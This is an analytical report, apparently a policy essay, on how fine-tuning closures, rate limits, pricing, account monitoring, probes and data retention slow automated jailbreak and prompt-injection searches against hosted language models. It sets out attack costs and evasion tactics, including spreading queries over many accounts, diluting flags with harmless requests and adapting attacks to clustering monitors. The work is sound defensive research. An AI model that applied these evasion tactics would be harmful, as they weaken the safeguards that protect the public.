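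Approving customers individually would be hardest on people without a company behind them. In *Can non-enterprise users still access gemini, nano banana, and veo models*, a solo developer describes using a personal Gmail account to fine-tune models on Google's enterprise cloud, and worries that the platform's new name means individuals will lose access. The case suggests that "enterprise" in a product's name does not mean the provider has vetted its users.

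### The closures

Fine-tuning through the Gemini API ended in May 2025, when Google retired the last model that supported it, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash. Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API* gives this reason and directs customers to Vertex AI. A reply in *Gemini API fine-tuning disabled?* gives the same reason. In November 2025, Google still said it planned to bring fine-tuning back to the API.

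The closure came a month after the security fix, but Google has not connected the two, and it continued to sell fine-tuning on its enterprise cloud.

Customers lost the models they had already tuned and the ability to tune new ones. In *Gemini-1.5-flash-001-tuning is not found for API version v1beta*, a developer who had hoped for a grace period reports that previously tuned models still appeared in the customer's list but could no longer answer requests. Because Google keeps the weights, customers cannot move a tuned Gemini model elsewhere and have to repeat the training on another model.

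OpenAI is closing its service in stages. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never used fine-tuning can no longer start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that have not used a tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer train new ones |
| 23 October 2026 | Scheduled shutdown of tuned versions of six older models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and o4-mini |
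| 6 January 2027 | Active customers can no longer train new models |

OpenAI announced the closure of fine-tuning on the day it shut out new customers, but it gave active customers eight months' notice. Their tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are built on, which is a less abrupt end than Gemini API customers had.

OpenAI gave no reason for ending fine-tuning in its notice or in its email to customers, as a developer quotes it in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. That developer guesses that OpenAI wants to save money, and another, in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, suspects a shortage of computing power, but neither has inside knowledge. OpenAI did explain its separate decision to retire the older models in October, saying it wanted to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose a model.

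The closure in that second discussion also affected fewer models than the word suggests. By May 2026, OpenAI offered ordinary fine-tuning only on the GPT-4.1 family, and reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the model learns from scores for its answers, only on o4-mini. It had never extended fine-tuning to its newest models. One participant still worried that they had wasted money training a GPT-4.1 model that would eventually disappear.

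Whatever OpenAI's motive was, closing fine-tuning to newcomers keeps out attackers who want to retrain a model, along with every honest new developer. The 2025 minimum on learning rates could not have stopped those attackers, because they use ordinary settings.

### What customers can still train in December 2026

Google still offers fine-tuning to new customers on its enterprise cloud platform, the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI), and has expanded the choice of models. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, fine-tuning became generally available for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.1 Flash-Lite on 19 October 2026, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November. The notes up to 23 November list no fine-tuning for Gemini 4. Customers can therefore fine-tune Google's smaller and cheaper models but not its best ones, which limits what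 an attacker could gain by removing a model's safeguards.

Even paying customers can have trouble keeping a tuned model in service. *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models* describes a customer who ran a business product on a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google planned to retire on 17 June 2026. When the customer wrote, they could not fine-tune any Gemini 3 model to replace it. Gemini 3 fine-tuning became generally available four months after the planned retirement date, and only for the smaller models.

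A tuned model may cost more to use than the original. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists the price as 1.5 times the standard rate if the customer keeps the model in a particular region, and the standard rate if Google may run it anywhere. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, that is about $1.24 per million input tokens and $6.19 per million output tokens with the regional restriction, and $0.75 and $3.75 without it. These are introductory prices, and the standard rates double in January 2027. The surcharge is unrelated to security, and an attacker can avoid it by letting Google run the model anywhere.

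According to Google Cloud's guide, the enterprise service still returns the training loss for each step of a job on Gemini 2.0 Flash, along with the share of tokens the model predicted correctly and the number of tokens predicted. Customers can adjust the learning rate through a multiplier. The guide does not mention a minimum, so it is unclear whether the one Google set in April 2025 applies to this service. If it does not, the main obstacles to a similar search would be the charge for training, the limit on simultaneous jobs and the larger batches. The service also did not screen training data for harmful content when Murphy and colleagues tested it in 2025.

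In autumn 2026, Google Cloud also opened a preview of reinforcement fine-tuning that lets customers write their own scoring rules and monitor training metrics in real time. Research on leaks from fine-tuning has so far dealt with the older method, in which customers supply the correct answers.

In April 2025, Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock, let customers fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. The limits on fine-tuning this model were the tightest in the comparison by Labunets's team: customers had to use a learning-rate setting of at least 0.1 and could not choose the batch size. Amazon also screened the training data, though imperfectly. It may have changed these restrictions since then.

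Microsoft offers fine-tuning of OpenAI's models on its own cloud, where OpenAI's closing dates don't apply. For three GPT-4 models, Microsoft checks the training data and the finished model, and it doesn't charge for jobs that fail.

A developer who wants more freedom can train an open-weight model. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes a managed service for models such as Llama 3.1. Customers can change all the weights or use LoRA, a cheaper method that adjusts only a small part of the model. Brown describes how customers can instead rent the hardware and run the training themselves, which lets them choose their own settings and see every training figure. Limiting the reported loss would protect nothing for an open-weight model, because anyone can download the original and calculate its loss exactly.

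## How far do rate limits and prices slow an automated attack?

A provider can close its fine-tuning service, but it has to keep answering ordinary requests because that is what it sells. It can still limit how many requests each customer sends and charge for each one. Rate limits make an attack slower and prices make it more expensive, both roughly in proportion to the number of queries, so they matter much more for the search that beat Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers with 660,000 queries than for an attack that needs 20.

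### How the limits work

Providers usually set several *rate limits*, such as requests per minute, tokens per minute and requests per day, and the API rejects further requests once a customer reaches any of them. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the allowance refills continuously, so a limit of 60 requests a minute may allow only one request a second. A customer's *usage tier* sets these limits and rises as the customer spends more.

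The table shows the limits for Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* is the source for the second set. Google publishes its spending caps, but customers can see its limits for each model only in their accounts.

| Provider | Tier | Requests per minute | Tokens per minute | Spending cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Start | 4,000 | 500,000 in, 100,000 out | $500 a month |
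| Anthropic | Build | 10,000 | 1.5 million in, 300,000 out | $1,000 a month |
| Anthropic | Scale | 13,000 | 4 million in, 800,000 out | $200,000 a month |
| OpenAI | Build | 5,000 | 1 million | set for each customer |
| OpenAI | Launch | 10,000 | 4 million | set for each customer |
| OpenAI | Grow | 15,000 | 40 million | set for each customer |
| Google | Tier 1 | not published | not published | $250 |
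| Google | Tier 2 | not published | not published | $2,000 |
| Google | Tier 3 | not published | not published | $20,000 to over $100,000 |

OpenAI's rate limits mainly manage capacity. The company says they exist to prevent abuse, share access fairly and control the load on its servers. Its example of abuse is someone flooding the API to disrupt the service, which an attacker searching for a jailbreak has no reason to do. OpenAI also asks customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute to increase their usage by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that rate, a customer can go from one million to 40 million tokens a minute in two and a half hours, so the guideline protects the servers from a sudden surge but barely delays an attacker.

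Anthropic has raised its rate limits on newer models. A Start-tier customer can send 1,000 requests a minute to Claude Opus 5 and 4,000 to its successor, Opus 5.5. The newer model is presumably at least as useful to an attacker, so the higher limit probably reflects how much traffic Anthropic can handle.

Security plays a larger part in the limits on new accounts. Anthropic may place a new customer in an Evaluation tier, with lower, unpublished limits, partly to prevent fraud and abuse. The limits then rise automatically as the customer builds a history. Google requires $100 in payments and a three-day wait for Tier 2, and $1,000 and a 30-day wait for Tier 3. OpenAI sets the tier by how much credit the customer has bought. Respan, a software company, says a customer can reach OpenAI's top tier by buying $500 of credit, without contacting its staff.

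An attacker can therefore meet all of these published conditions immediately by paying, except Google's waiting periods. A new Google customer running a $330 search would reach the $250 cap of Tier 1 and have to wait until the fourth day to continue. At Anthropic, the same search fits under the $500 cap of the Start tier. An older version of Anthropic's page shows a $100 cap for the entry tier, but a customer could raise it to $500 by buying $40 of credit.

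### How long a search takes

For a search of *N* queries with *t* tokens each, the minimum time in minutes is

$$T=\frac{N}{\min(r,\;R/t)},$$

where *r* is the limit on requests per minute and *R* is the limit on tokens per minute. The stricter of the two limits decides. The next table ignores token limits and compares three attacks from earlier sections. The 20-call attack is the one that broke 85% of forbidden requests to GPT-5, and the prompt injection is the one Google developed against Gemini 2.5 Flash using only the model's answers.

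| Limit | Jailbreak (20 calls) | Prompt injection (2,160 queries) | Search against classifiers (660,000 queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 a minute | about 1 second | 2 minutes | 11 hours |
| 50 a minute | 24 seconds | 43 minutes | 9 days |
| 5 a minute | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 3 months |
| 250 a day | same day | 9 days | 7 years |

The real times would be longer, especially for the 20-call attack, because the attacker has to read each answer before writing the next request. But to make that attack take a month, a provider would have to allow less than one call a day, and customers would not pay for such a service.

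Limits of 50 or five requests a minute would slow the large search, but they are far below what the companies now sell. At 4,000 requests a minute, the search would take less than three hours if only the request limit applied. Anthropic's token limits are stricter, and allow 4,000 requests a minute only if the average request has at most 125 tokens and the average answer at most 25. If each query contained 500 tokens and needed only a very short answer, a customer on the Start tier could send 1,000 a minute, and the search would again take 11 hours. If each answer also contained 500 tokens, the output limit would allow only 200 requests a minute, and the search would take more than two days. Token limits therefore slow an attack that has to read long answers more than one that only needs to know whether the classifier blocked a request.

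Whether a delay matters depends on how long the rest of the work takes. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of its attack on the classifiers, reports that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with the institute's help. For someone like that, another 11 hours would make little difference, nine days would be a nuisance, and three months would be longer than the work itself. A delay also gives the provider more time to notice the search and change the classifier, which could make the attacker's progress useless.

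Daily limits slow long searches more than per-minute limits do. A reply in *Reached the Rate Limit AGAIN*, a thread on Google's developer forum, lists older limits for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Free users could send ten requests a minute but only 250 a day, so they could use up the day's allowance in 25 minutes. Tier 1 customers could send 1,000 a minute and 10,000 a day. Under the Tier 1 per-minute limit alone, the large search would take 11 hours, but the daily limit would stretch it to 66 days. An honest developer testing a program might never notice a daily limit of 10,000, but a business that sorts 50,000 messages a day could not work under it.

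The free tier is poorly suited to a long search, but it is enough for short attacks. An allowance of 250 requests a day covers twelve attacks of 20 calls each. Providers can prevent free attacks on their best models by keeping those models out of the free tier. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists no free allowance for the company's most capable model.

All these times assume a single account. Anthropic and OpenAI set limits per organisation, and Google sets them per project, so an attacker who can split a search across ten accounts could finish in about a tenth of the time.

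### One request can contain a thousand attempts

A limit on requests does not work if each request can hold many attempts. The search that used Gemini's leaked training loss took 90 training jobs and 900 ordinary queries per case, or 990 requests. At five requests a minute, the customer could have sent them all in under three and a half hours. If Google had counted each of the 1,000 versions in every job as a request, the search would have taken twelve and a half days under the same limit.

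Labunets and colleagues met no rate limit on these jobs, and the only bottleneck they knew of was the slowdown on a single account. They note that an attacker could avoid it by using several trial accounts. These accounts came with free credits, so using them could have saved money as well as time.

Anthropic lets customers send non-urgent work in batches of up to 100,000 requests, and it already counts each request in a batch towards a limit on how many can wait in the queue. That limit is 200,000 on the Start tier. A fine-tuning service could count training examples in the same way. The ordinary job in the previous section's comparison would then use 1,500 of the customer's allowance, while one Gemini search would use 90,000.

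However, an attack might get through even if such a limit isn't very generous. In simulations on Gemma 2, an open-weight Google model, Labunets and colleagues got good results with 125 versions per round, and going beyond 1,000 brought no significant gain. An attacker may be able to succeed with fewer queries than the researchers used in a published attack.

### Price as a barrier

If Anthropic had doubled its prices, the API charges for the search against its classifiers would have risen from $330 to $660. Someone prepared to spend weeks on an attack would hardly give up over another $330, but a company that spends $10,000 a month on the API would pay an extra $120,000 a year. A provider would have to multiply its prices by 100 to raise the attacker's bill to $33,000.

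Short attacks are even less sensitive to price. OpenAI charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for its most capable model. At those prices, twenty calls with 1,000 input and 1,000 output tokens each cost 96 cents in total, and doubling the prices would raise that to $1.92. The same doubling would raise the cost per jailbreak in Microsoft's automated search from 29 to 58 cents on the better defended models.

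A provider could instead set a minimum charge per request. A minimum of one cent would make the search against the classifiers 20 times as expensive, but a business that sorts a million short messages a month would pay at least $10,000. The business's work and the search look much alike on a bill, since both consist of many short requests with short answers.

Differences in safeguards seem to affect the cost of an attack far more than any price change a provider could realistically make. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, estimated in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) the cost of reliably jailbreaking each of four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, though a cheaper attack that it didn't try may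 exist. Even so, a provider with weak safeguards could probably raise an attacker's costs more by improving those safeguards than by raising prices for every customer.

### What falling prices change

The price of a given level of AI ability is falling quickly. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that it has fallen about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, since 2023, based on the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. A summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), gives a more extreme example. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent, a 750-fold fall. At the average rate, the price would have fallen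 about 47-fold.

Attackers who use a second model to write attempts or judge the answers can save money by switching to the cheapest model that is good enough. Microsoft's search cost about $116, and more than half of that went to judges. If the judges cost $60 and their price fell to one-thirteenth, with other costs unchanged, the total would fall to about $61, and calls to the target would make up a larger share of it.

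The attacker cannot switch to a cheaper target in the same way, because anyone who wants to attack the newest model has to pay whatever its provider charges. The 13-fold figure compares the cost of the same performance over time, usually after a move to a newer or smaller model, so it does not describe the price of a particular model. That price can even rise, as Google's introductory price for Gemini 3.8 Flash will in January 2027.

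An attacker who will accept last year's level of ability can choose from more models. If a new model offers that ability at a thirteenth of the price and an attack needs the same number of queries, a $330 search would cost about $25. But if the new model also has better safeguards and the attack needs 13 times as many queries, the search would cost $330 again. Prices would have to fall at the average rate for nearly two years to offset the hundredfold difference that FAR.AI found between models available at the same time.

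Under a fixed rate limit, a search takes just as long when queries get cheaper. At five requests a minute, 660,000 queries take three months whether they cost $330 or $25 in total. Falling prices therefore make rate limits more useful relative to charges, provided that companies don't raise the limits as their computing becomes cheaper.

### Limiting blocked requests instead

General rate limits delay long searches, such as those for universal jailbreaks against strong classifiers. They do little against attackers who adapt their requests after reading a few answers, and they slow an honest customer as much as an attacker who sends the same number of requests. A limit on *blocked* requests would better distinguish attackers from honest customers, because a search against a classifier triggers a great many flags and ordinary work triggers few.

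Suppose the provider pauses an account for one minute after each blocked request. The table assumes that the classifier blocks 0.38% of honest customers' requests and half of the search's queries. The first figure matches the increase in refusals in Anthropic's test of its classifiers. The second is illustrative because the institute has not published the actual share.

| | Requests | Blocked | Total pause |
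|---|---|---|---|
| Small business, one day | 1,000 | about 4 | 4 minutes |
| Large company, one day | 1,000,000 | 3,800 | 63 hours |
| Search against classifiers | 660,000 | 330,000 | 229 days |
| 20-call jailbreak | 20 | at most 20 | at most 20 minutes |

The provider would have to limit every customer to two requests a minute to delay the search by 229 days with a general limit. The pause causes the same delay, and the small business loses four minutes a day. However, the pause doesn't stop the 20-call jailbreak, and it would not have applied to most of the Gemini search, which ran through training jobs.

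The pause would be unworkable for the large company, which would accumulate 63 hours of delay every day. For such customers, the provider could slow an account only when the blocked share of its requests passes a threshold, such as 1%. An attacker could try to stay within the threshold by adding harmless requests that the classifier doesn't block. To keep 330,000 blocked requests to 1% of the total, the attacker would have to send 33 million requests, which would cost $16,500 at the search's average of a twentieth of a cent each. That is 50 times the original bill, without any increase in the provider's prices.

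The threshold would be harder to set for customers whose work resembles the misuse the classifier is meant to detect. A classifier for biological misuse will probably block far more than 0.38% of a vaccine developer's requests, and the share could exceed 1% without the company doing anything wrong.

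## Can monitoring catch the search before it succeeds?

A rule that slows an account after blocked requests is a simple form of batch-level monitoring, which looks for misuse across many requests or accounts. A long search leaves many signs that such a monitor could detect. The software that beat Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers sent 660,000 queries, many of them small variations on earlier ones, and set off a very large number of flags.

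The text that the search produces is much harder to notice than the search itself, because an attacker can use it in a single request that raises no flag. A provider that judges each exchange separately therefore sees thousands of flags before the attack works, but may see none afterward.

Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, write the difference as a formula. An ordinary safety classifier *C* judges the request *x*ₜ by itself. A *stateful* classifier *C*ₛ also uses a record *S* of earlier traffic:

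$$C(x_t)\in\{0,1\},\qquad C_s(x_t,S_{t-1})\in\{0,1\},\qquad S_t=U(S_{t-1},x_t).$$

Here 1 means "block", and *U* is the rule that updates the record after each request. The record may be as simple as a count of flags for each account, or it may cover the content of every customer's conversations. A fuller record lets the provider detect more but requires it to know more about its customers.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) recommends batch-level monitoring, such as banning accounts after repeated flags, because its attack on the classifiers is a general method that a provider cannot patch like a single flaw. Davies and colleagues suggest that providers borrow from ordinary computer security by combining several sources of evidence, checking traffic both live and afterwards, and designing the whole system on the assumption that some individual exchanges will get through. Anthropic and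 OpenAI have reproduced AISI's attack and developed measures against it.

However, AISI's accounts were exempt from bans, so its experiment shows that the warning signs exist but not how quickly a provider would have acted on them.

### What closing accounts would cost each side

Suppose that the classifier flags a share *q* of the *N* queries in a search, that the provider closes an account after *k* flags, and that a new account costs *a* dollars. The attacker then has to spend an additional

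$$a\cdot\frac{qN}{k}.$$

If the classifier flags half of the search's 660,000 queries, it raises 330,000 flags. With a limit of 100 flags per account, the attacker needs 3,300 accounts. At $1 each, the accounts cost $3,300, ten times as much as the queries. Each account lasts for about 200 queries, or 12 seconds at 1,000 queries a minute. The flag rate, the flag limit and the account price are all assumptions, and the total cost of the accounts is proportional to the price of each one.

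A stricter limit costs the attacker more but also closes more honest customers' accounts. Suppose a provider has a million honest customers, of whom 900,000 send 1,000 requests a month, 90,000 send 10,000, and 10,000 send 100,000. The count of flags resets every month, and the error rate is the same for every customer. The last two columns use the error rates that Sabolić and colleagues measured for an ordinary classifier (0.35% of honest requests) and a stateful one (3.5%).

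| Account closes after | Accounts the attacker needs | Cost at $1 each | Honest accounts closed a month, 0.35% error | Honest accounts closed a month, 3.5% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 flags | 33,000 | $33,000 | about 103,000 | about 1,000,000 |
| 100 flags | 3,300 | $3,300 | about 10,000 | about 100,000 |
| 1,000 flags | 330 | $330 | practically none | about 10,000 |

Even in the middle row with the lower error rate, about three-quarters of the closed accounts belong to honest customers. These are the provider's 10,000 largest customers, because customers who send more requests are more likely to reach a fixed limit. At the higher error rate, the provider would have to raise the limit to 1,000 flags to keep the number of honest customers who lose their accounts the same, and the attacker would then pay only $330 for accounts.

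A limit on the rate of flags works better. Suppose the provider closes an account only if 100 of its latest 1,000 requests raised flags. The attacker still reaches that limit after about 200 queries and needs 3,300 accounts. Honest customers average 3.5 flags per 1,000 requests at the lower error rate and 35 at the higher one, so almost none would lose their accounts. The attacker could dilute the flags with harmless requests, but would have to pay for them, as in the previous section's example of a 1% threshold.

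Monitoring mistakes most affect customers whose work resembles misuse, and flags are fairly common on the most capable models. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports Anthropic's statement that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 trigger in under 5% of sessions. Some of these triggers are justified, but a business with 10,000 sessions a month could see several hundred flagged, so a provider can't treat every flag as evidence of an attack.

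### Grouping requests that resemble each other

Counting flagged requests does not take their content into account. Sabolić and colleagues tested a monitor that also groups requests by meaning. Software turns each request into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The monitor adds each request to the closest group, or starts a new group if none is close enough. Once a group reaches a set size, a second language model reads a sample of it, beginning with any requests that the ordinary classifier blocked. If the group looks like an attack, the monitor blocks every later request that falls into it.

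Once the monitor blocks every variant, the attacker's software gets no feedback to guide its search. The monitor doesn't use account information, so it can group the attacker's queries even when they come from many accounts.

The team tried two automated searches on 35 forbidden requests. AISI's attack could make up to 250,000 queries per request. Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), which uses a second model to rewrite the attempt, could make up to 9,600 queries.

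| | Ordinary classifier | Classifier with grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Success of AISI's search | 77% | 0% |
| Success of PAIR | 80% | 9% |
| Honest requests blocked | 0.35% | 3.5% |

The improvement is large, but the grouping monitor also added about eight times as many refusals of ordinary requests as Constitutional Classifiers did in Anthropic's test. Sabolić's team left reducing these mistakes to future work, and its ordinary requests came from public collections, which may not resemble a provider's real traffic. The team's classifiers were general-purpose OpenAI models given written instructions, so a provider that trained classifiers for the job might get better figures in every row.

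The success rates in the first two rows apply to attackers who ignore the monitor. When the team adapted its attacks to the monitor, they succeeded on up to 100% of the requests. Grouping would therefore stop someone who runs existing software unchanged, but a provider can't rely on it alone against skilled attackers.

### Following a customer, or a campaign

The grouping monitor comes from research on a different problem, in which each request is harmless and only the combination is dangerous. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) studies an attacker who splits a forbidden question into innocent-looking parts. Detectors that check one prompt at a time had trouble noticing the attack, but monitors that track all of a user's queries showed promise.

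The history of a single account is not enough if the attacker uses several accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites a case that Anthropic published in 2025. Attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, against about thirty targets and divided the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive work. Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions.

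Brown's team built a system to do this automatically while the attack is under way. An ordinary monitor first gives each conversation a suspicion score. The system then groups similar conversations across all accounts, and if several in a group are moderately suspicious, a language model reads them together. To test it, the team hid simulated cyberattacks among a much larger number of legitimate conversations.

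| Honest conversations per attack conversation | What the monitor reads | Attack campaigns caught | Honest conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Related conversations together | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Related conversations together | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Reading related conversations together helped in both settings, but by only about six to twelve percentage points. The scoring is also somewhat lenient, because a campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses any of its harmful requests. Real traffic probably contains far more than 100 honest conversations for each attack, and the monitor's advantage shrinks as honest traffic grows. At an error rate of 1.47%, a provider with a million honest conversations would refuse 14,700 of them.

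Speed is less of a problem. The second model reads so few conversations that about 99% of requests have almost no additional delay.

In the test most relevant to automated jailbreak searches, six people attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months. They could see its scores and groups, and produced more than 100,000 attacks. Brown and colleagues had designed the monitor to catch cyberattacks split into parts, but it also caught ordinary jailbreaks because the attackers reused variants of the same text in new sessions and under new user names. This supports AISI's recommendation, since an automated search reuses its own text far more than a person does. Brown and colleagues add that an attacker who works hard enough to hide the evidence can still complete part of a task.

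### Reading the model's internal activity

Both kinds of grouping depend on the quality of the first warning. A provider can get that warning from a probe, which reads a model's internal activity instead of its text. Only someone with access to the weights can run one, which gives the provider of a hosted model an advantage over its attackers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all published research on probes for detecting misuse. Anthropic's and Google's designs use probes as a first check that takes little compute, and pass suspicious exchanges to a language model.

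*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., November 2026) describes a probe for Beam, Reflection AI's language model. The probe gives a new harm score after every token. It also carries information forward from earlier in the conversation, so it can recognise a harmful step in a long task. The team trained it on more than a million labelled pieces of conversations, so it learned where harm occurred as well as whether a conversation contained any.

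The probe detected 93.1% of the harmful pieces in new conversations, while a monitor built from Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that reads the text, detected 72.7%. The team had set both to flag at most 5% of the harmless conversations in a separate collection, but the probe flagged 5.44% of the harmless ones in the final test. Running the probe on an additional processor reduced the model's output by 0.6%.

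To test the probe against attacks, the team replayed attempts in which the security company Gray Swan had got past Beam's other safeguards.

| | Without the probe | With the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded without a flag | 8.27% | 0.56% |
| Forbidden behaviours with at least one such success | 77 of 88 | 16 of 88 |

The first row shows a fifteenfold improvement, but in the second, some attack still got through for nearly one behaviour in five. The second row matters more if the attacker needs only one success and can try as often as they like. If the provider counts flags, however, the first row matters too, because the probe flagged about 14 successful attempts for every one it missed. An attacker looking for an attempt that the probe misses would probably raise many flags first.

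These were recorded attacks, and Gray Swan's software had received no feedback from the probe. An attacker who could see which attempts the probe blocked might do better, as attackers did when they adapted their attacks to Sabolić's monitor.

The probe wrongly flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary programming sessions, but 5.73% of 750 harmless questions about computer security. A security company would therefore be wrongly flagged far more often than most of the provider's other customers. The monitors that read text wrongly flagged at most 0.09% of the programming sessions, although they judged each session as a whole instead of checking it continuously.

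### Alarms that come too early

A monitor that can tell harmful conversations from harmless ones may still raise the alarm at the wrong moment. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested this in October 2026 with about 6,200 simulated conversations and 17 monitor set-ups. In some conversations the user divided a harmful task into innocent-looking steps, and in others a third party planted the instruction. They checked whether the first alarm came between the model's first harmful commitment and the completion of the task.

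The better monitors scored a harmful conversation above a harmless one about 95% of the time for divided tasks and 99% for prompt injections, where guessing would achieve 50%. But when false alarms were limited to 10%, monitors that scored the model's actions gave their first alarm within the marked period in only 33 to 50% of the divided tasks. Most of the other alarms came too early, often during preparatory steps that caused no harm themselves.

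The monitor's score on prompt injections also depended on what it rated. When it rated the overall intent of the conversation, it scored 52%, hardly better than guessing. When it rated the model's latest action, given the same conversation, it scored 98.5%. The user's request in a prompt injection is innocent, so evidence about the user's intentions can mislead the monitor.

The benchmark also included conversations in which the model refused at the first harmful step. Most of the monitors still flagged 28 to 48% of these. Pramod and colleagues count such flags as mistakes, since no harm followed, and warn that these monitors are not ready to control real traffic. But refused attempts can help a provider detect a search, because a search consists largely of them. A provider could record each refusal without interrupting the customer, and act only if refusals accumulate.

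### Attacks that leave little to notice

The 20-call attack on GPT-5 can raise at most 20 flags per forbidden request, so a limit of 100 flags would never stop an attacker who makes only one request. A limit of ten might stop some attempts, but in the example above it would also close about 103,000 honest accounts a month. An attacker with 100 forbidden questions might make 2,000 calls and so could raise many more flags. Monitoring is therefore more likely to catch an attacker who needs help with a long procedure than one who wants a single answer.

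The search that used Gemini's leaked training loss was long but hard to notice. Monitoring conversations would have missed 99% of the attempts, because they took place in training jobs, which looked much like other customers' jobs and produced no refusals. A provider could look for similarity within training data, where a thousand versions of one document might stand out, but the grouping tests described above covered only requests and conversations.

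When an attacker uses a finished prompt injection, any flags appear on the victims' accounts. Comparing requests across accounts might still show that many victims' assistants had read the same planted text.

If the attacker runs the search on another model, such as an open-weight one, the provider sees none of it. If the resulting text also works on the hosted model, the first request the provider receives may be the successful attack.

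Monitoring also has to be fast. At 1,000 queries a minute, the large search against the classifiers takes 11 hours, so a provider that reviews its flags once a day could easily discover the search only after it has finished. An automatic limit of 100 flags would close the first account within seconds. A late discovery is still useful if the provider has kept logs of the attempts, because it can study them to improve its classifier.

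### What providers record and enforce

By default, OpenAI logs all use of its API to monitor for abuse and keeps the logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or a need to prevent harm requires it. The logs may contain prompts, answers and classifier results. Some customers can get approval to keep their content out of these logs, an arrangement called *zero data retention*. Businesses that handle medical records or trade secrets have good reasons to ask for it.

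Thirty days of logs are enough to recognise a long search. Even at five queries a minute, they would contain 216,000 queries, about a third of the search against the classifiers. An exemption from retention matters much more than the length of the retention period, because it can leave the monitor with no earlier requests to compare with new ones.

In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering this exemption for its most capable models. Customers who use these models must now let Anthropic keep their prompts and answers for at least 30 days, and longer during a safety investigation. Jetstream Security's *AI Advisory* quotes Anthropic as saying that the models need safeguards that "operate over a retained window of usage data" rather than on one request at a time. AISI makes essentially the same argument.

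Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 on those terms. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI ability, would not run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed its private questions. In September, Anthropic began gradually relaxing the retention rules. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that a new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, will eventually combine the privacy of zero retention with safeguards against misuse. According to a help page updated for Fable 5.2, Anthropic will notify some organisations with zero retention that they can keep it when using Fable, while the retention rules still apply to the others.

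OpenAI had announced a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) says the system looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* gave September as the planned start. It also says that OpenAI already keeps images its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, even for customers with zero retention, because the law requires it to report them.

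Both companies want to keep a useful record *S* without keeping the requests *x*. This is easy for the simplest monitors, since a count of flags reveals little about a customer's business. It is harder for monitors that group requests, because their second model has to read what customers wrote. Neither company said when it announced its system what it would treat as a cyberattack or as unsafe use, so customers could not tell which legitimate work might set off an alarm.

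Companies that build products on a hosted model may need to keep their own logs. A product with thousands of users can look like a single customer to the provider, so the provider may not be able to tell which user is running a search. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that such companies should expect attacks as part of normal operation and keep records for investigating them. The paper lists repeated attempts to get past refusals as one sign of misuse.

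A provider can respond to a flag without closing the account. According to Forrester, Anthropic's safeguards on Fable 5 can block a query about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. An honest customer flagged by mistake may still get a usable answer, so the error harms them less than a refusal would.

Outsiders have little evidence of how accurately providers make these decisions. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) could not test the monitors the main AI companies use internally, and found no public evaluation of them. The eleven systems they could test each judged one prompt at a time. Depending on the system, they detected between 0.2% and 87% of disguised harmful prompts and wrongly flagged between 0% and 18.9% of harmless ones.

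## Who should get access, and who decides?

Monitoring often ends with the provider closing an account, which hinders the attacker only as much as getting another account does. In the previous section's example, the attacker went through 3,300 accounts because the provider closed each one after 100 flags. The attacker will hardly notice this if each account takes an email address and a minute of computer time, but will probably give up if each takes a different person's passport. Per-account rate limits have the same weakness.

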